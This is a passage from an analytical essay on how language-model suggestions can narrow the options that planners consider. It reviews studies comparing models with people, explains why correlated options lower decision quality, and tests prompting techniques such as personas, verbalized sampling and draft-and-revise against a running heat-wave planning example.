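People wrote both kinds of alternative for 164 of the dilemmas. They were graduate students or held graduate degrees. They had half an hour of training and worked under supervision so that they could not use AI. Thirteen models wrote alternatives for the same dilemmas. Evaluators compared the human alternatives with those of three models on a sample of 100 items. The table shows how often, on average, each source won against the other three.

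| Criterion | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise, overall | 29.3% | 58.0% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| Compromise, feasibility | 33.3% | 49.8% | 57.3% | 59.5% |
| Reframed, overall | 23.7% | 67.7% | 55.2% | 53.5% |
| Reframed, feasibility | 43.0% | 43.8% | 59.3% | 33.8% |

Evaluators clearly preferred the models' alternatives overall. The models' lead was smaller on feasibility, where people's reframed alternatives did about as well as GPT-5's and better than Qwen's. GPT-5 was the best at changing the terms of a dilemma but not at producing something workable. Separate expert ratings showed a similar pattern. GPT-5 scored 90 out of 100 for shifting the frame, against 60 for people, but only 79.5 against 76 for whether its reframed alternatives suited the scenario.

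These results show that models can move beyond the options in a request when instructed to. The prompt for reframed alternatives asked for a principle, a line of reasoning or a stakeholder's perspective that was missing from the first two. An official could use the same instruction on a finished list of heat-wave measures, and it might bring in the landlords and neighbours whom the list left out.

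The win rates overstate how well the models compare with people. The human writers aimed to finish at least fifteen dilemmas in about two hours, or about eight minutes to read each one and write two alternatives. A planning team would spend much longer. The study also measured the quality of individual alternatives, not how varied they were. Each model wrote only one compromise and one reframed alternative per dilemma, and might have written nearly the same two each time if asked a hundred times.

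Choi and colleagues also asked people and fifteen models to choose among the four options. The added options came from people for 164 dilemmas and from GPT-5 for the other 143. People chose an added option about equally often whether a person (60.4%) or GPT-5 (62.2%) had written it. The models chose one in 41.0% of the dilemmas where the added options came from people and 82.0% of those where they came from GPT-5.

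The gap doesn't prove that models favour text written by models, because the two groups contain different dilemmas. But people's choices barely differed between the same two groups. If models do have this preference, using one to shorten a list of human and model proposals could remove human proposals that people would have considered just as good. Choi and colleagues found a similar gap for nearly all the models, so using a second company's model would not necessarily correct it.

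### Scenarios, battle plans and policy proposals

Planners also need options when they imagine possible futures. In scenario planning, a group writes several stories about how the present could develop and prepares for each. Shell used the method in the early 1970s, and its leaders had already worked through a scenario of disrupted oil supplies when the 1973 embargo began. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) notes that a workshop usually produces three to five stories, and that tunnel vision can lead participants to the futures that feel most familiar.

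Language models can draft such stories quickly, but Abdelwahed and colleagues cite earlier findings that the drafts read smoothly but often contradict themselves. Their program searches for futures without a language model. An analyst writes down which events can happen and under what conditions, and the program works out every outcome that a limited number of those events can produce.

In one test, the researchers started from the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, each of which could be at war or not, which gives 2¹⁵, or 32,768, conceivable combinations. With at most five events, the program found eight possible outcomes, including all three wars that broke out among these countries over the next five years. In a second test, on shipping through the Suez Canal, the program found both the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from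 the Red Sea, but missed the halts in factory production in January 2024.

The program does not favour any outcome, so familiar ones get no advantage at that stage. Familiarity can still influence the analyst who decides which events are possible. The researchers also tested the program on events that had already happened, so hindsight may have helped them choose what to include.

The US Air Force compared people and machines more directly in an experiment called DASH 2, in which software suggested courses of action (possible plans for a military task). Air University reports that the software produced 30 times more options than human teams, with similar accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Breaking Defense (2025) adds that the tools were about 400 times faster than human staff, but that not all of their plans would have worked.

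In the next experiment, DASH 3, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable. The best software took less than a minute, and 97% of its plans were viable, according to an Air Force article by Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, so selection explains part of the gap.

None of these figures measures breadth. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems average 300 per problem, but many of them could be the same attack with a different route or refuelling point. An officer quoted by Henley gives the example of a bomber that can approach its target from several directions. Such variations are useful to a commander, but they wouldn't reveal an alternative to bombing. The experiments are also weak evidence about language models in particular, because the tools could combine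 language models with other software or not use them at all.

In an earlier experiment, *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had language models write plans and compared them with plans by a human expert and other AI methods in a military version of the game StarCraft II. They included excerpts from military doctrine in the prompt, which helps a model write plans that officers can use but could also keep the plans close to what the doctrine already recommends.

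*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of human experts in a wargame with those of language models that simulated the players. The two agreed broadly but differed in individual actions. People with different characters may respond differently to the same threat, but describing the simulated players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the models' choices. A planner who varied the characters to widen the options would therefore have gained little with those models, which are now two years old.

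The closest comparison of models with people on government policy is *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025), which compared proposals on China's social security by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o with those of human researchers. It judged DeepSeek-R1 more innovative than the researchers. The model proposed systemic reforms involving several government departments, with numerical targets and timetables.

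That seems to contradict the climate study, where systemic proposals became rare. One likely reason is that a detailed policy proposal has room for reforms that a one-sentence answer leaves out. But targets and timetables add detail to a proposal without adding an alternative to it, and the study of policy proposals used a qualitative assessment, which doesn't show how large the models' advantage was. That study also warns that such reforms may be sound in theory but poorly suited to the institutions that have to carry them out. To reduce heat deaths, a model could write a detailed plan for evening visits by health workers without knowing that the city has no health workers to spare.

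## When a narrow list makes a decision worse

A model's omissions matter only if they could change what somebody does. The argument that narrow lists do harm has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Later analysis can choose only among the options on the list.
2. People seldom notice which options are missing.
3. Similar options tend to succeed or fail together.
4. A narrow list therefore lowers the value of the best option that somebody can expect to find on it.

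### Analysis cannot add what the list lacks

Engelmann and Gettys (1983) point out in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* that experts who fail to think of the best actions can't make up for it by evaluating well. They can only pick the best of the actions they did think of.

More computing power doesn't let a search find options that are missing from its list. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to search for good combinations of measures against political manipulation with generative AI. Members of the public had proposed 31 measures, which give just over two billion (2³¹) combinations. A 32nd measure would double that number, but the algorithm could search the new combinations only if somebody added the measure first.

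In *Surprising but true*, Nutt (1999) followed 356 decisions by managers in the United States and Canada for two years each and found that half of them failed. Managers developed several options in fewer than 20% of the decisions. When they did, the success rate was 70% instead of 56%. In one case, an air-conditioning manufacturer took up another company's idea for a solar heat pump and spent eight years trying to build one part of it. The chief executive never considered a heat pump without that part, or another way to heat and cool homes efficiently, and gave up only when energy prices fell.

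The 14-point difference is weaker evidence than it seems. Nutt counted a decision as a success mainly if the organisation adopted it and kept using it, so an unwise merger counted as a success once it was complete. Managers who developed several options may also have been more careful in other ways. Part of the benefit may have come from persuasion, because alternatives let a manager show colleagues why the preferred option is better. Nutt's earlier study of 168 decisions, *The Identification of Solution Ideas During Organizational Decision Making* (1993), also took the merit of each decision into account. Managers in that study often imposed a single ready-made solution but seldom succeeded with it.

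### People rarely notice the gaps

*Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) describes a study in which University of Oklahoma students proposed solutions to a real parking shortage on their campus, with no time limit. The researchers pooled the proposals, merged minor variations and had people rate the value of each one on a scale where the best scored 100. The typical student listed 11.2 actions, of which two or three scored above 45, while the pool contained 25 actions that scored above 45.

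| Proposal | Rated value | Students who thought of it |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the campus trolley and local transit | 100 | 7% |
| Build a multi-storey car park | 77.5 | 63% |
| Add more spaces for small cars | 60 | 7% |
| Have employees park further away and take the trolley | 60 | 3% |
| Build car parks around the town and bus students in | 57.5 | 3% |

The student newspaper was covering the idea of a multi-storey car park at the time, which probably explains why so many students thought of it. Someone would have had to ask ten students for a slightly better than even chance of hearing the top-rated idea.

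The students underestimated how many good actions they had missed, typically guessing between three and five. Gettys's explanation is that people judge how complete a list is by searching their memory, and that search has just failed to find the missing ideas. Paying students for good ideas made little difference.

Gettys, Pliske and colleagues (1987) later published a journal article on the subject, *An evaluation of human act generation performance*.

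Some people think of many more options than others. Engelmann and Gettys asked twelve graduate students and twelve undergraduates how a foreign student with no money and no right to work could get by. The graduate students listed 213 actions and the undergraduates 127. The graduate students also scored almost twice as high on a test that asks for unusual uses of common objects, and the researchers attribute their longer lists more to that ability than to expertise. Although their lists differed so much in length, the two groups gave similar estimates of how many reasonable actions they had missed, typically four and five.

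The people in these experiments all wrote their own lists. An official who reads a model's list hasn't searched their own memory, so they may be even less likely to notice a gap, but the experiments didn't test that.

### Options that fail together

Longer pool hours, air-conditioned buses and cooling centres in libraries don't help people who can't leave home. If most of the people at risk can't leave home, all three measures fail for the same reason.

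A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the value of each option comes from a standard normal distribution, so the average is 0 and about two thirds of options lie between −1 and 1. Suppose also that the official can assess every option perfectly and chooses the best. If ρ is the correlation between the values of any two options, the value of option i consists of a part Z that all the options share and a part εᵢ of its own:

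Vᵢ = √ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ.

Choosing well can't improve Z, because it is the same for every option. The expected value of the best of n options is therefore

√(1 − ρ) × mₙ,

where mₙ is the expected value of the best of n independent options. This is about 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten. With a correlation of 0.75, the square root is 0.5, so the best of ten is worth only 0.77, less than the best of three independent options.

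| Options on the list | Expected value of the best | Chance that all are below average |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent options | 0.85 | 12.5% |
| Ten independent options | 1.54 | 0.1% |
| Ten options in three groups | 1.25 | 3% |
| Ten options, all correlated at 0.75 | 0.77 | 20% |

The three-group list resembles the official's, with groups of four, three and three measures. The correlation between measures is 0.75 within a group and zero between groups. The best of these ten options is worth almost as much as the best of six independent ones. Near-duplicates therefore add some value, since one way of offering cool air may work better than another. But if all the options resemble each other, it takes fourteen to match three independent ones.

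The benefit of a wider list also depends on how much the options differ in value. Halving the spread halves every expected value in the table. A city choosing between two similar libraries for a cooling centre would gain little by considering a third like them.

Nobody knows how strongly the results of the policies on a real list are correlated. An embedding similarity of 0.8 between two policies doesn't imply that their results have a correlation of 0.8, because policies described in similar words can succeed or fail for different reasons. No one seems to have traced a worse outcome back to a narrow list from a language model either, so the argument that such lists make decisions worse is based on this reasoning and on older evidence about people.

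### When a narrow list is good enough

Options often become familiar because they work. In Nutt's study, 71% of the decisions that managers made by combining the best practices of several organisations stayed in use for two years, compared with 63% when managers designed something new, though the 71% comes from only 21 decisions. In the parking experiment, the idea that most students thought of had the second-highest value in the pool. Stopping at the familiar options is reasonable when many organisations have faced the same decision in similar conditions and would have noticed a failure, as with buying standard equipment.

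Conditions can differ between places in ways that are easy to overlook. One chief executive in Nutt's study looked to the University of Iowa's medical centre for a way to govern the University of Minnesota's. Iowa's centre had a state-wide monopoly on specialised care for the poor, which gave it control over a lot of revenue, so its structure was no guide for a hospital with competitors. A city with newly hot summers could make the same mistake by copying the heat plan of a city where most homes have air conditioning. Using a language model adds a further problem, because the options it suggests most often are common in text but may not be common in practice.

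Long lists also take more time to assess. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite evidence that people who face more than a few alternatives tend to consider only a small subset. Spreading the same effort over more options can make each assessment less accurate. If r is the correlation between the official's assessments and the true values, the expected value of the chosen option is r times the figure for perfect assessment. That expected value is 0.77 for ten independent options assessed with r = 0.5, and 0.80 for three assessed with r = 0.95.

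A short list is therefore better when each option needs an expensive study, or when the decision is urgent or easy to reverse, but only if the three options really differ. If the correlation between them is 0.75, even perfect assessment would give only 0.42. Nutt warns that time pressure is often artificial. Managers in his study who compared several sources saved time overall because they had fewer problems to fix afterwards.

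Some narrowing removes only bad answers, as the measurements on Olmo 3 showed for tasks with checkable answers. Losing a bad option makes no difference if the official would have rejected it anyway. It helps when the option is dangerous and hard to recognise as bad, such as a wrong dose of a painkiller. But removing bad options doesn't add good ones. In the first parking experiment, about 20% of the proposals were impractical or fanciful. When Gettys's team paid other students specifically for good actions, those students still came up with only two or three.

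Finally, even a narrow list from a model may be better than what one person would write alone in ten minutes, since the typical student had few good ideas. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, GPT-4o also broadened its ideas within a session about as fast as a person did. A model's list is less useful for a decision that already involves a team, because different people start from different ideas. For a city's heat plan, the fair comparison is with the lists that its health workers, housing officers and engineers would write separately.

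### Many cities with the same adviser

A list can be good enough for each city but too narrow for the country. A hundred cities that try a variety of measures can learn from each other which ones save lives, but if they all open cooling centres, they learn only about cooling centres.

Scientific research may already show this pattern. Hao and colleagues analysed 41 million papers in a 2026 *Nature* study and found that scientists who used AI were more productive, but that the range of topics under study became narrower. The study is only indirect evidence about lists of options, because it covers many kinds of AI tools and scientists may choose AI for topics that already have plenty of data.

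Almirall and Tucci (2026), in *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, simulated how learning from the same sources can reduce variety over time. Each of 100 firms makes 48 yes-or-no decisions, and the effect of one decision can depend on others. A firm changes one decision at a time and keeps the change if its performance improves. When no single change helps, the firm can learn from others in one of two ways:

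- It looks at ten other firms and copies part of the best one, without checking whether that part suits its own situation.
- It compares up to ten practices from a shared catalogue, which contains patterns common among the leading firms, and adopts the one that works best in its own situation.

The simulation ran for 400 rounds. Over the last 200, the share of firms with a distinct set of decisions fell from 98.0% to 83.9% with copying and from 97.5% to 91.5% with the catalogue. The two methods showed no detectable difference at the halfway point, but by the end the catalogue had led to more variety, and its best firm did better than the best firm under copying. The harm from copying may therefore take years to appear.

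Firms also gained more from comparing options when the population was more varied. Letting firms compare ten practices instead of one raised the best firm's performance by 0.0091 in the most varied populations, but by only 0.0004 in the most uniform ones. This fits the calculation for correlated options, in which choosing among similar options gains little.

Almirall and Tucci also changed the conditions suddenly, so that old decisions had new effects. Even after a complete change, 93% of the practices in the catalogue were still common among the leading firms, although they no longer helped a firm choose well. A practice can therefore stay popular after it stops working, which weakens the case for trusting familiar options when conditions change.

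The simulation doesn't include a language model, but Almirall and Tucci use AI as an illustration, comparing reliance on a common AI source to copying the best firm. That comparison fits an official who adopts a model's first suggestion, but one who asks for ten options and judges each against local conditions is more like a firm using the catalogue. Variety still fell among firms using the catalogue, though more slowly than among firms that copied. The simulation doesn't show how much of this difference came from local judgement, because the catalogue also gave firms different practices to choose from.

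In another version, every firm that learned from the catalogue had to adopt its most common practice. The firms became more different from one another, because each adapted in its own way to a practice that suited it badly. Yet the best firm performed worse. A national rule that every city must open cooling centres could fail in the same way, even if the cities' plans remained varied.

### What the CRAFT principles ask about alternatives

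*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models in policymaking* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) is an academic brief by researchers at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, not official government guidance. Its advice for policymakers who use language models covers control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency, but contains no explicit instruction to look for alternatives. The brief divides policymaking into collecting, interpreting and synthesising information, and drafting policies, so drawing up options isn't a separate task.

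An official could follow much of this advice and still have only three ideas. Rigour means checking the model's information against original sources, accountability means naming the person responsible for each decision, and transparency means disclosing how the official used the model. None of these steps would reveal that the three ideas do nothing for people in hot bedrooms at night.

Fairness comes closest to requiring breadth. Fourie and colleagues ask policymakers to identify which groups, ideas and perspectives the model has under-represented, and to consult sources beyond the model. In the heat-wave example, that could lead the official to talk to top-floor tenants. Control helps indirectly. It includes keeping the ability to work without the model, and staff who can still write their own list can compare it with the model's. The brief doesn't explain how to find under-represented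 ideas, but the hand-sorting procedure described earlier would reveal many of them.

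## Asking in ways that widen the list

Changing the request is the easiest remedy, but while some changes widen the list a great deal, others mostly change the wording. Which change helps also depends on whether the options are too similar within one session or across separate sessions, because a prompt that makes sessions differ more from each other can narrow the list in each one.

### Temperature and min-p

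Raising a model's temperature, which makes its output more random, widens the list only a little. When Deng and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5, its 99 sessions covered 97 combinations instead of 89, still less than half the number people covered. At 2.0, the text was often too garbled for the team to sort. Changing the temperature is free where the setting exists, but gpt-5.6-sol doesn't offer it.

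Min-p discards every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. In the customer-service example from the first section, the most likely step had a probability of 0.637 at temperature 1, so a fraction of 0.1 gives a cut-off of about 0.064. This removes "Deny request", at 0.019, and keeps the other three steps. Min-p could therefore increase variety only indirectly, by letting the user raise the temperature further before the text turns into nonsense.

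Even that benefit is doubtful. Schaeffer and two co-authors had earlier reanalysed the ratings that min-p's inventors collected from people. They report that the inventors had left out a third of the scores, and that the full data showed no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. The inventors' second set of ratings showed none either. *Artificial Hivemind* cites min-p's failure to argue that developers must change how they train models. But if min-p doesn't increase variety, we can't infer from its failure whether other remedies would work.

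### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the typicality-bias explanation, also proposed a remedy that needs only one more sentence in the prompt. It works as follows:

1. Ask for several answers instead of one, each with the probability that the model would give it.
2. If the answers are still too familiar, ask only for those with a probability below some ceiling, such as 10%.
3. Draw one answer at random according to the stated probabilities, or simply read them all.

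Language models tend to produce typical text, so a request for one answer tends to return the favourite. Asking for a distribution reduces this problem because the most typical reply is then a spread of answers. On poems, stories and jokes, the team reported that this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of a direct request. The team also tested it on simulated dialogue, open-ended questions and generating training data.

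An official who asks for ten measures should expect a smaller gain, because the direct request in that comparison asked for only one answer. The diversity scores for creative writing also came from embeddings, which are affected by wording.

The stated probabilities are at best a rough ranking of heat-wave measures. The model generates them as text and doesn't take them from its internal numbers. For US states, they came close to real frequencies in training text, but nobody has comparable frequencies for heat-wave measures. The technique has failed if the supposedly unlikely measures fall into the same categories as the likely ones, or if the same "unlikely" measures appear in every new session.

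### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether a few extra words are enough. They asked fifteen models for metaphors on twelve topics, using a plain request and five alternatives, and collected 50 answers for each combination of model, topic and wording. The alternatives:

- added the word "creative";
- asked for something original and memorable without clichés;
- asked for inspiration from an unexpected field;
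- gave the model the role of a poet known for startling images;
- told it to think of the metaphor most models would produce, then choose a different approach.

All five made the answers more varied, as measured by embeddings. The poet did best, raising the effective rank of the pooled answers (roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary) from 43.7 to 120.2. The average dissimilarity between answers rose much less, from 0.341 to 0.443. The poet's answers were about a quarter shorter than the plain ones, so longer answers don't explain the gain.

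It is less clear that the models had more ideas. A language model sorted a sample of the answers to the plain request, the poet and the instruction to avoid the usual metaphor by core idea. Among the answers it could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of answers it couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%. An idea counted only if at least 10 of the 100 sampled answers shared it. The unclassified answers may therefore include the rare ideas that a planner wants, or they may just be obscure.

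Rewording also did little to make the models' answers differ from one another. Only the request for an unexpected field increased the average dissimilarity between their typical answers, by 4%.

These gains don't necessarily contradict Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes made while a model is in use can't by themselves repair the loss of variety. They tested only one such change, switching off the written reasoning, and measured variety against the base model. Schaeffer's team changed the wording and measured variety against the same models' default answers. Answers can be much more varied than the default and still less varied than the base model's.

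When Zhang's team had Tulu write poems, asking for probabilities recovered much of the variety lost in training, but not all of it. Schaeffer's results therefore don't show that a prompt can restore everything training removed, though a planner doesn't need the base model's errors back.

### Creativity methods and distant analogies

Many organisations use structured methods to help people think of ideas. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) turned six of these methods into prompts for five models. The six methods included brainstorming, design thinking, TRIZ (a method for inventors that looks for conflicts between requirements) and SCAMPER (a checklist of changes, such as substituting or combining parts). The team also wrote four short prompts specifically for language models and two plain ones for comparison. The tasks came from 81 briefs, ranging from designing an irrigation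 system to promoting diversity at a university.

All the methods beat the plain prompts, including one that asked for as many "diverse and creative" solutions as possible. But elaborate methods had no clear advantage. The most novel ideas came from a brainstorming prompt and two of the prompts written for models, with TRIZ close behind. One of those two prompts told the model to "go beyond obvious answers" and include wild, futuristic or playful directions.

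Novelty here means distance in embedding space from the ideas that the plain prompts produced, so a familiar idea in extravagant language could score well. Nobody rated whether the ideas were useful. The different models' ideas also still resembled each other and leaned strongly towards digital technology. If the official asks five models for wild ideas and they all suggest apps, the prompt has changed the style more than the options.

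Carichon and colleagues also added adjectives to the briefs. Surprising adjectives made the ideas more novel but less different from each other. A request for a "festive" heat-wave plan, for example, might well produce ten unfamiliar measures that are all festivals. Asking from one unusual angle shifts all the ideas in the same direction, so widening the list requires asking from several.

Another way to avoid obvious ideas is to borrow from an unrelated subject. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) gave people and seven models an everyday product, such as a backpack, and a random source of inspiration, such as a cactus, and asked them to turn a property of the source into a new feature of the product. In the comparison condition, they started from an unmet need of the product's users. A model rewrote all the ideas in the same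 style, and about a thousand people then rated them on five-point scales.

The analogies raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93 but gave the models no significant benefit. The models' ideas were more original than people's in both conditions. The two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, did gain from distant sources, by 0.12 points for the more distant half of the pairs and 0.24 points for the most distant tenth.

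People and models also used the sources differently. Given a car and a pickle, many people suggested bumpy green paint, while a model suggested tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches. For heat waves, a beehive might be a useful source, because bees divide the work of cooling it. Some fetch water and others fan, which could suggest a rota in which some neighbours make calls and others deliver ice. But the experiment measured the originality of single ideas, so it doesn't show that analogies widen a list. Starting from an unmet need worked about as well for most models and keeps the request closer to the problem.

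### Ordinary personas

A persona prompt asks the model to answer as a described person. Deng and colleagues gave each of 99 sessions a different persona and asked for ten fitness products, one at a time. In one condition, the personas were well-known fitness industry figures, such as the founders of Nike and Lululemon. In another, they were drawn at random from a public collection of over 200,000 descriptions, including a dairy farmer, a hospice nurse supervisor and a retired accountant.

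The ordinary personas raised GPT-4o's total from 89 combinations to 208, the same number that 99 people covered, and the entrepreneur personas raised it to 164. With ordinary personas, the first ideas of ten sessions covered 14.05 categories, nearly as many as those of ten people, so the personas almost removed the shared starting point.

A persona seems to help by giving a session a different starting point from the others, not by being famous or creative. Deng and colleagues suggest that entrepreneurs from one industry appear together so often in the training text that their names lead the model to similar ideas. A dairy farmer and a hospice nurse supervisor have less in common. On this view, a persona that provides a different starting point is worth adding, however realistic or detailed it is. A nurse persona doesn't give the model a nurse's experience, so the official still needs to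 ask a nurse.

Ordinary personas have a smaller advantage in gpt-5.6-sol, where they reached 198 combinations and entrepreneur personas reached 172. The two kinds of persona produced equally varied first ideas.

Within a session, personas make fixation worse. GPT-4o added 0.875 new categories with each additional idea when given an ordinary persona, compared with 1.023 without one. Over a list of ten, the persona loses about one category. The persona description stays in the conversation, so it influences every idea. A persona is a poor choice for someone who will run only one session. Across several sessions with different personas, the gain in variety is much larger than this loss, and the main drawback is having more lists to sort. If the first ideas from different personas fall into the same few categories, the personas are too alike.

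*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) used personas to represent the range of possible positions on policy subjects such as healthcare and policing. A model wrote one statement from the perspective of each of 100 personas, drawn from a set based on the US census. Such a set covers the population better than random descriptions do. But when looking for options, the official may also want personas it would rarely include, such as the owner of an ice factory.

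### The draft-and-revise prompt

Deng and colleagues adapted this prompt from De Freitas and colleagues. In the original, the model lists thirty short titles, makes them bolder and more different from one another, then describes each in a paragraph. Deng and colleagues shortened this to ten titles with one-sentence descriptions. They tested the shorter prompt alone and with ordinary personas, and repeated the whole experiment with two newer models.

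| Prompt, 99 sessions | GPT-4o | gpt-5.6-sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Combinations covered** | | | |
| Plain | 89 | 68 | 63 |
| Fitness entrepreneurs | 164 | 172 | 196 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 198 | 215 |
| Draft-and-revise | 162 | 144 | 135 |
| Ordinary personas with draft-and-revise | 264 | 263 | 274 |
| **New categories per further idea** | | | |
| Plain | 1.023 | 0.992 | 0.895 |
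| Ordinary personas | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.680 |
| Draft-and-revise | 1.354 | 1.410 | 1.204 |
| Ordinary personas with draft-and-revise | 1.067 | 1.215 | 0.995 |

Draft-and-revise had the largest effect within a session, adding about three categories to a GPT-4o list of ten. It did not reliably make separate sessions start with different ideas. Across ten sessions, the first ideas became only slightly more varied with GPT-4o and less varied with Gemini. With gpt-5.6-sol, they rose from 4.22 categories to 8.25, still far below the 13.05 reached with ordinary personas.

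In samples of 83, GPT-4o covered 240 combinations with both prompts, while people working without the procedure covered 196. Another 83 people followed a similar procedure, writing ten short summaries and then making them more distinct. They covered 184 combinations, and their rate of new categories hardly changed. The model's lead is smaller with few sessions. Ten gpt-5.6-sol sessions with both prompts covered 68 combinations on average, and ten people covered 59.

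It is uncertain which part of the prompt is responsible, because the plain sessions produced one idea at a time and the draft-and-revise sessions produced all ten at once. When the team had GPT-4o revise ideas it had already written one by one, the total rose only from 85 to 103 combinations, compared with 152 in the main test. With personas, it rose from 190 to 203. A list seems hard to widen once the model has written it out in sentences.

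GPT-4o probably never wrote the short titles, because the prompt told it to return only the ten finished ideas and it has no hidden reasoning in which to write anything else. If so, its gain must have come from producing the whole list at once, from the instruction to be bold and different, or from both. Visible titles are still useful because they let a reader see which ideas the revision removed.

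Deng and colleagues call the draft-and-revise technique chain-of-thought prompting, a name that usually refers to reasoning step by step towards an answer. A reasoning model's hidden reasoning is different from this technique, because a plain request doesn't direct it towards variety. Gpt-5.6-sol is a reasoning model, yet with a plain request it covered fewer combinations than GPT-4o. The draft-and-revise prompt more than doubled gpt-5.6-sol's total. The team ran the model at a low reasoning setting, so longer reasoning might do better, but a planner shouldn't assume that a reasoning model has already compared its ideas and made them varied.

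The prompt takes one longer request, and it helps only if the reader sees the resulting list. In the climate study, the revised list contained unusual measures that disappeared when the model had to choose one sentence.

### Different or usable?

The largest gains in variety come from experiments that didn't check whether the new ideas were good. Deng and colleagues counted categories, so a useless product in a new category raised the score as much as a good one. Carichon's team relied on automatic scores, and Schaeffer's team didn't settle how good the reworded answers were.

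In ratings collected by Liu and colleagues, the more original people found an idea, the less feasible they tended to find it (a correlation of −0.74). Usefulness was almost unrelated to originality (−0.08). Asking for bold or wild ideas will therefore probably add many impractical options, but the practical ones needn't be less useful than familiar ones.

People's most original ideas from the analogy task included a desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. The models' most original ideas scored 0.81 points higher for usefulness than people's, perhaps because the models borrowed how a thing works more often than how it looks. All the ideas were for consumer products, which are easier to judge than a change to landlord law.

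The simplest check is to count all the options, then count only those that somebody could carry out. If a new prompt adds twelve combinations to the heat-wave list and the people who would have to act consider four of them workable, the gain is four options. The other eight are worth keeping in a separate list with the reason for rejecting each, because some reasons are temporary. An option that needs a legal power the city lacks could become workable if the law changes, while one that would harm people should stay rejected.

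Recognising a good option can take more work than producing one. Chooi and colleagues prove this for statements meant to find common ground. In their definition, a group can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives. A group with 30% of the voters, for example, must agree on more than 70% of the alternatives, plus a tolerance ε. At least a share ε of all the statements always escapes blocking, so

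m = ln(1/δ) / ε

random statements will include an acceptable one with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 0.05, 60 statements are enough. *Identifying* an acceptable one takes a number of statements and voter judgements that grows with 1/ε². Halving the tolerance doubles the number of statements needed to produce one but quadruples the work of finding it.

In their procedure for finding it, a randomly chosen voter removes the statement they like least, then another does the same, until one remains. In simulations, a related veto method that used only 20 voters and 20 statements nearly always found a statement that the full population of 100 could accept. A compromise written by a model was usually somewhat worse, and with only conservative voters it was sometimes worse than a random statement. The voters were personas played by a model, so the experiment is weak evidence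 about real residents. It is still a reason not to let the model that wrote the options also decide which ones people would accept.

### A prompt sequence for heat deaths

The official could combine these techniques as follows. Only personas and draft-and-revise have been combined in a published experiment, so the first step is to record what the model suggests without any of the techniques.

1. Send a plain request in five new sessions: "List ten measures that would reduce deaths during heat waves in a city of 300,000 people. Give short titles only." Sort the fifty titles by hand. The request contains no examples, since even one mention of a cooling centre could steer the list.

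2. Write down ten personas before reading more answers. Five could come at random from a public collection. The other five could be people with different places in the problem, such as a top-floor tenant, a landlord of old flats, a night-shift bus driver, a pharmacist and a home-care nurse.

3. Give each persona its own new session: "Answer as [description]. List ten measures that would reduce deaths during heat waves in a city of 300,000 people, as short titles. Then revise the list so that no two measures depend on the same thing to work. Show both lists." Sort the titles from both lists, because the revision may drop something useful. This wording asks for real differences and avoids the word "bold", which might invite impractical ideas.

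4. In another new session, without a persona, ask for probabilities: "Suggest ten measures for the same city and purpose, with the probability that you would name each one if asked for only one. Include only measures below 5%." The new session needs the full description of the city and the purpose in place of "the same". Treat the percentages as a way of asking for rarer answers, not as facts.

5. Merge the duplicates, then start a new session with a short summary of what the plan contains: "A city's heat plan offers public cool places, warnings, and changes to streets and roofs. Which people at risk would it fail to help, and what does each of them need? Propose one measure for each need." On the original list of ten, this should at least bring up people who can't leave a hot bedroom at night.

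6. Only now ask for details. For each new kind of measure, the model can suggest who would have to act, what legal power and money they would need, and the most likely reason for failure. Someone from the organisation concerned then checks the answer and marks the measure as workable, workable under a stated condition, or unworkable.

If the last three personas add no new combinations, adding similar ones is unlikely to help. If they keep adding combinations but nobody can carry any of them out, the official should add more detail about the city's powers and budget to the request. Those details belong in a second round, because stating a limit too early can remove an option that another organisation could have carried out.

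## Building the option space part by part

Most of the prompts in the previous section push a model away from its usual answers without telling it where else to look. Two methods that predate language models give it places to look. One is to list everything the decision should achieve and come up with options that serve each aim. The other is to split options into parts, such as who acts and when, and work through the combinations. A model can help with both, but it can also narrow the result before anyone has written down an option.

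### Aims that people forget

An objective is something the decision-maker wants, written as a verb and an object, such as "reduce deaths at night" or "limit costs for tenants". Decision analysts distinguish *fundamental objectives*, which people want for their own sake, from *means objectives*, which matter only because they lead to something else. For the heat-wave official, reducing deaths is a fundamental objective, while increasing visits to cooling centres is a means objective that already assumes cooling centres are the answer.

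*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) found that people omit about half of their own objectives when they list them unaided. Business students listed everything that mattered to them in choosing an MBA programme or a summer internship. They then read a master list of about 30 objectives, ticked the relevant ones and matched their own items to it. The three groups, of 62, 70 and 28 students, ticked an average of 13.6, 14.3 and 14.8 objectives, but had listed only 6.0, 6.6 and 6.8 of these themselves. The third group missed over half even though its students were choosing an internship at the time and had a week to think.

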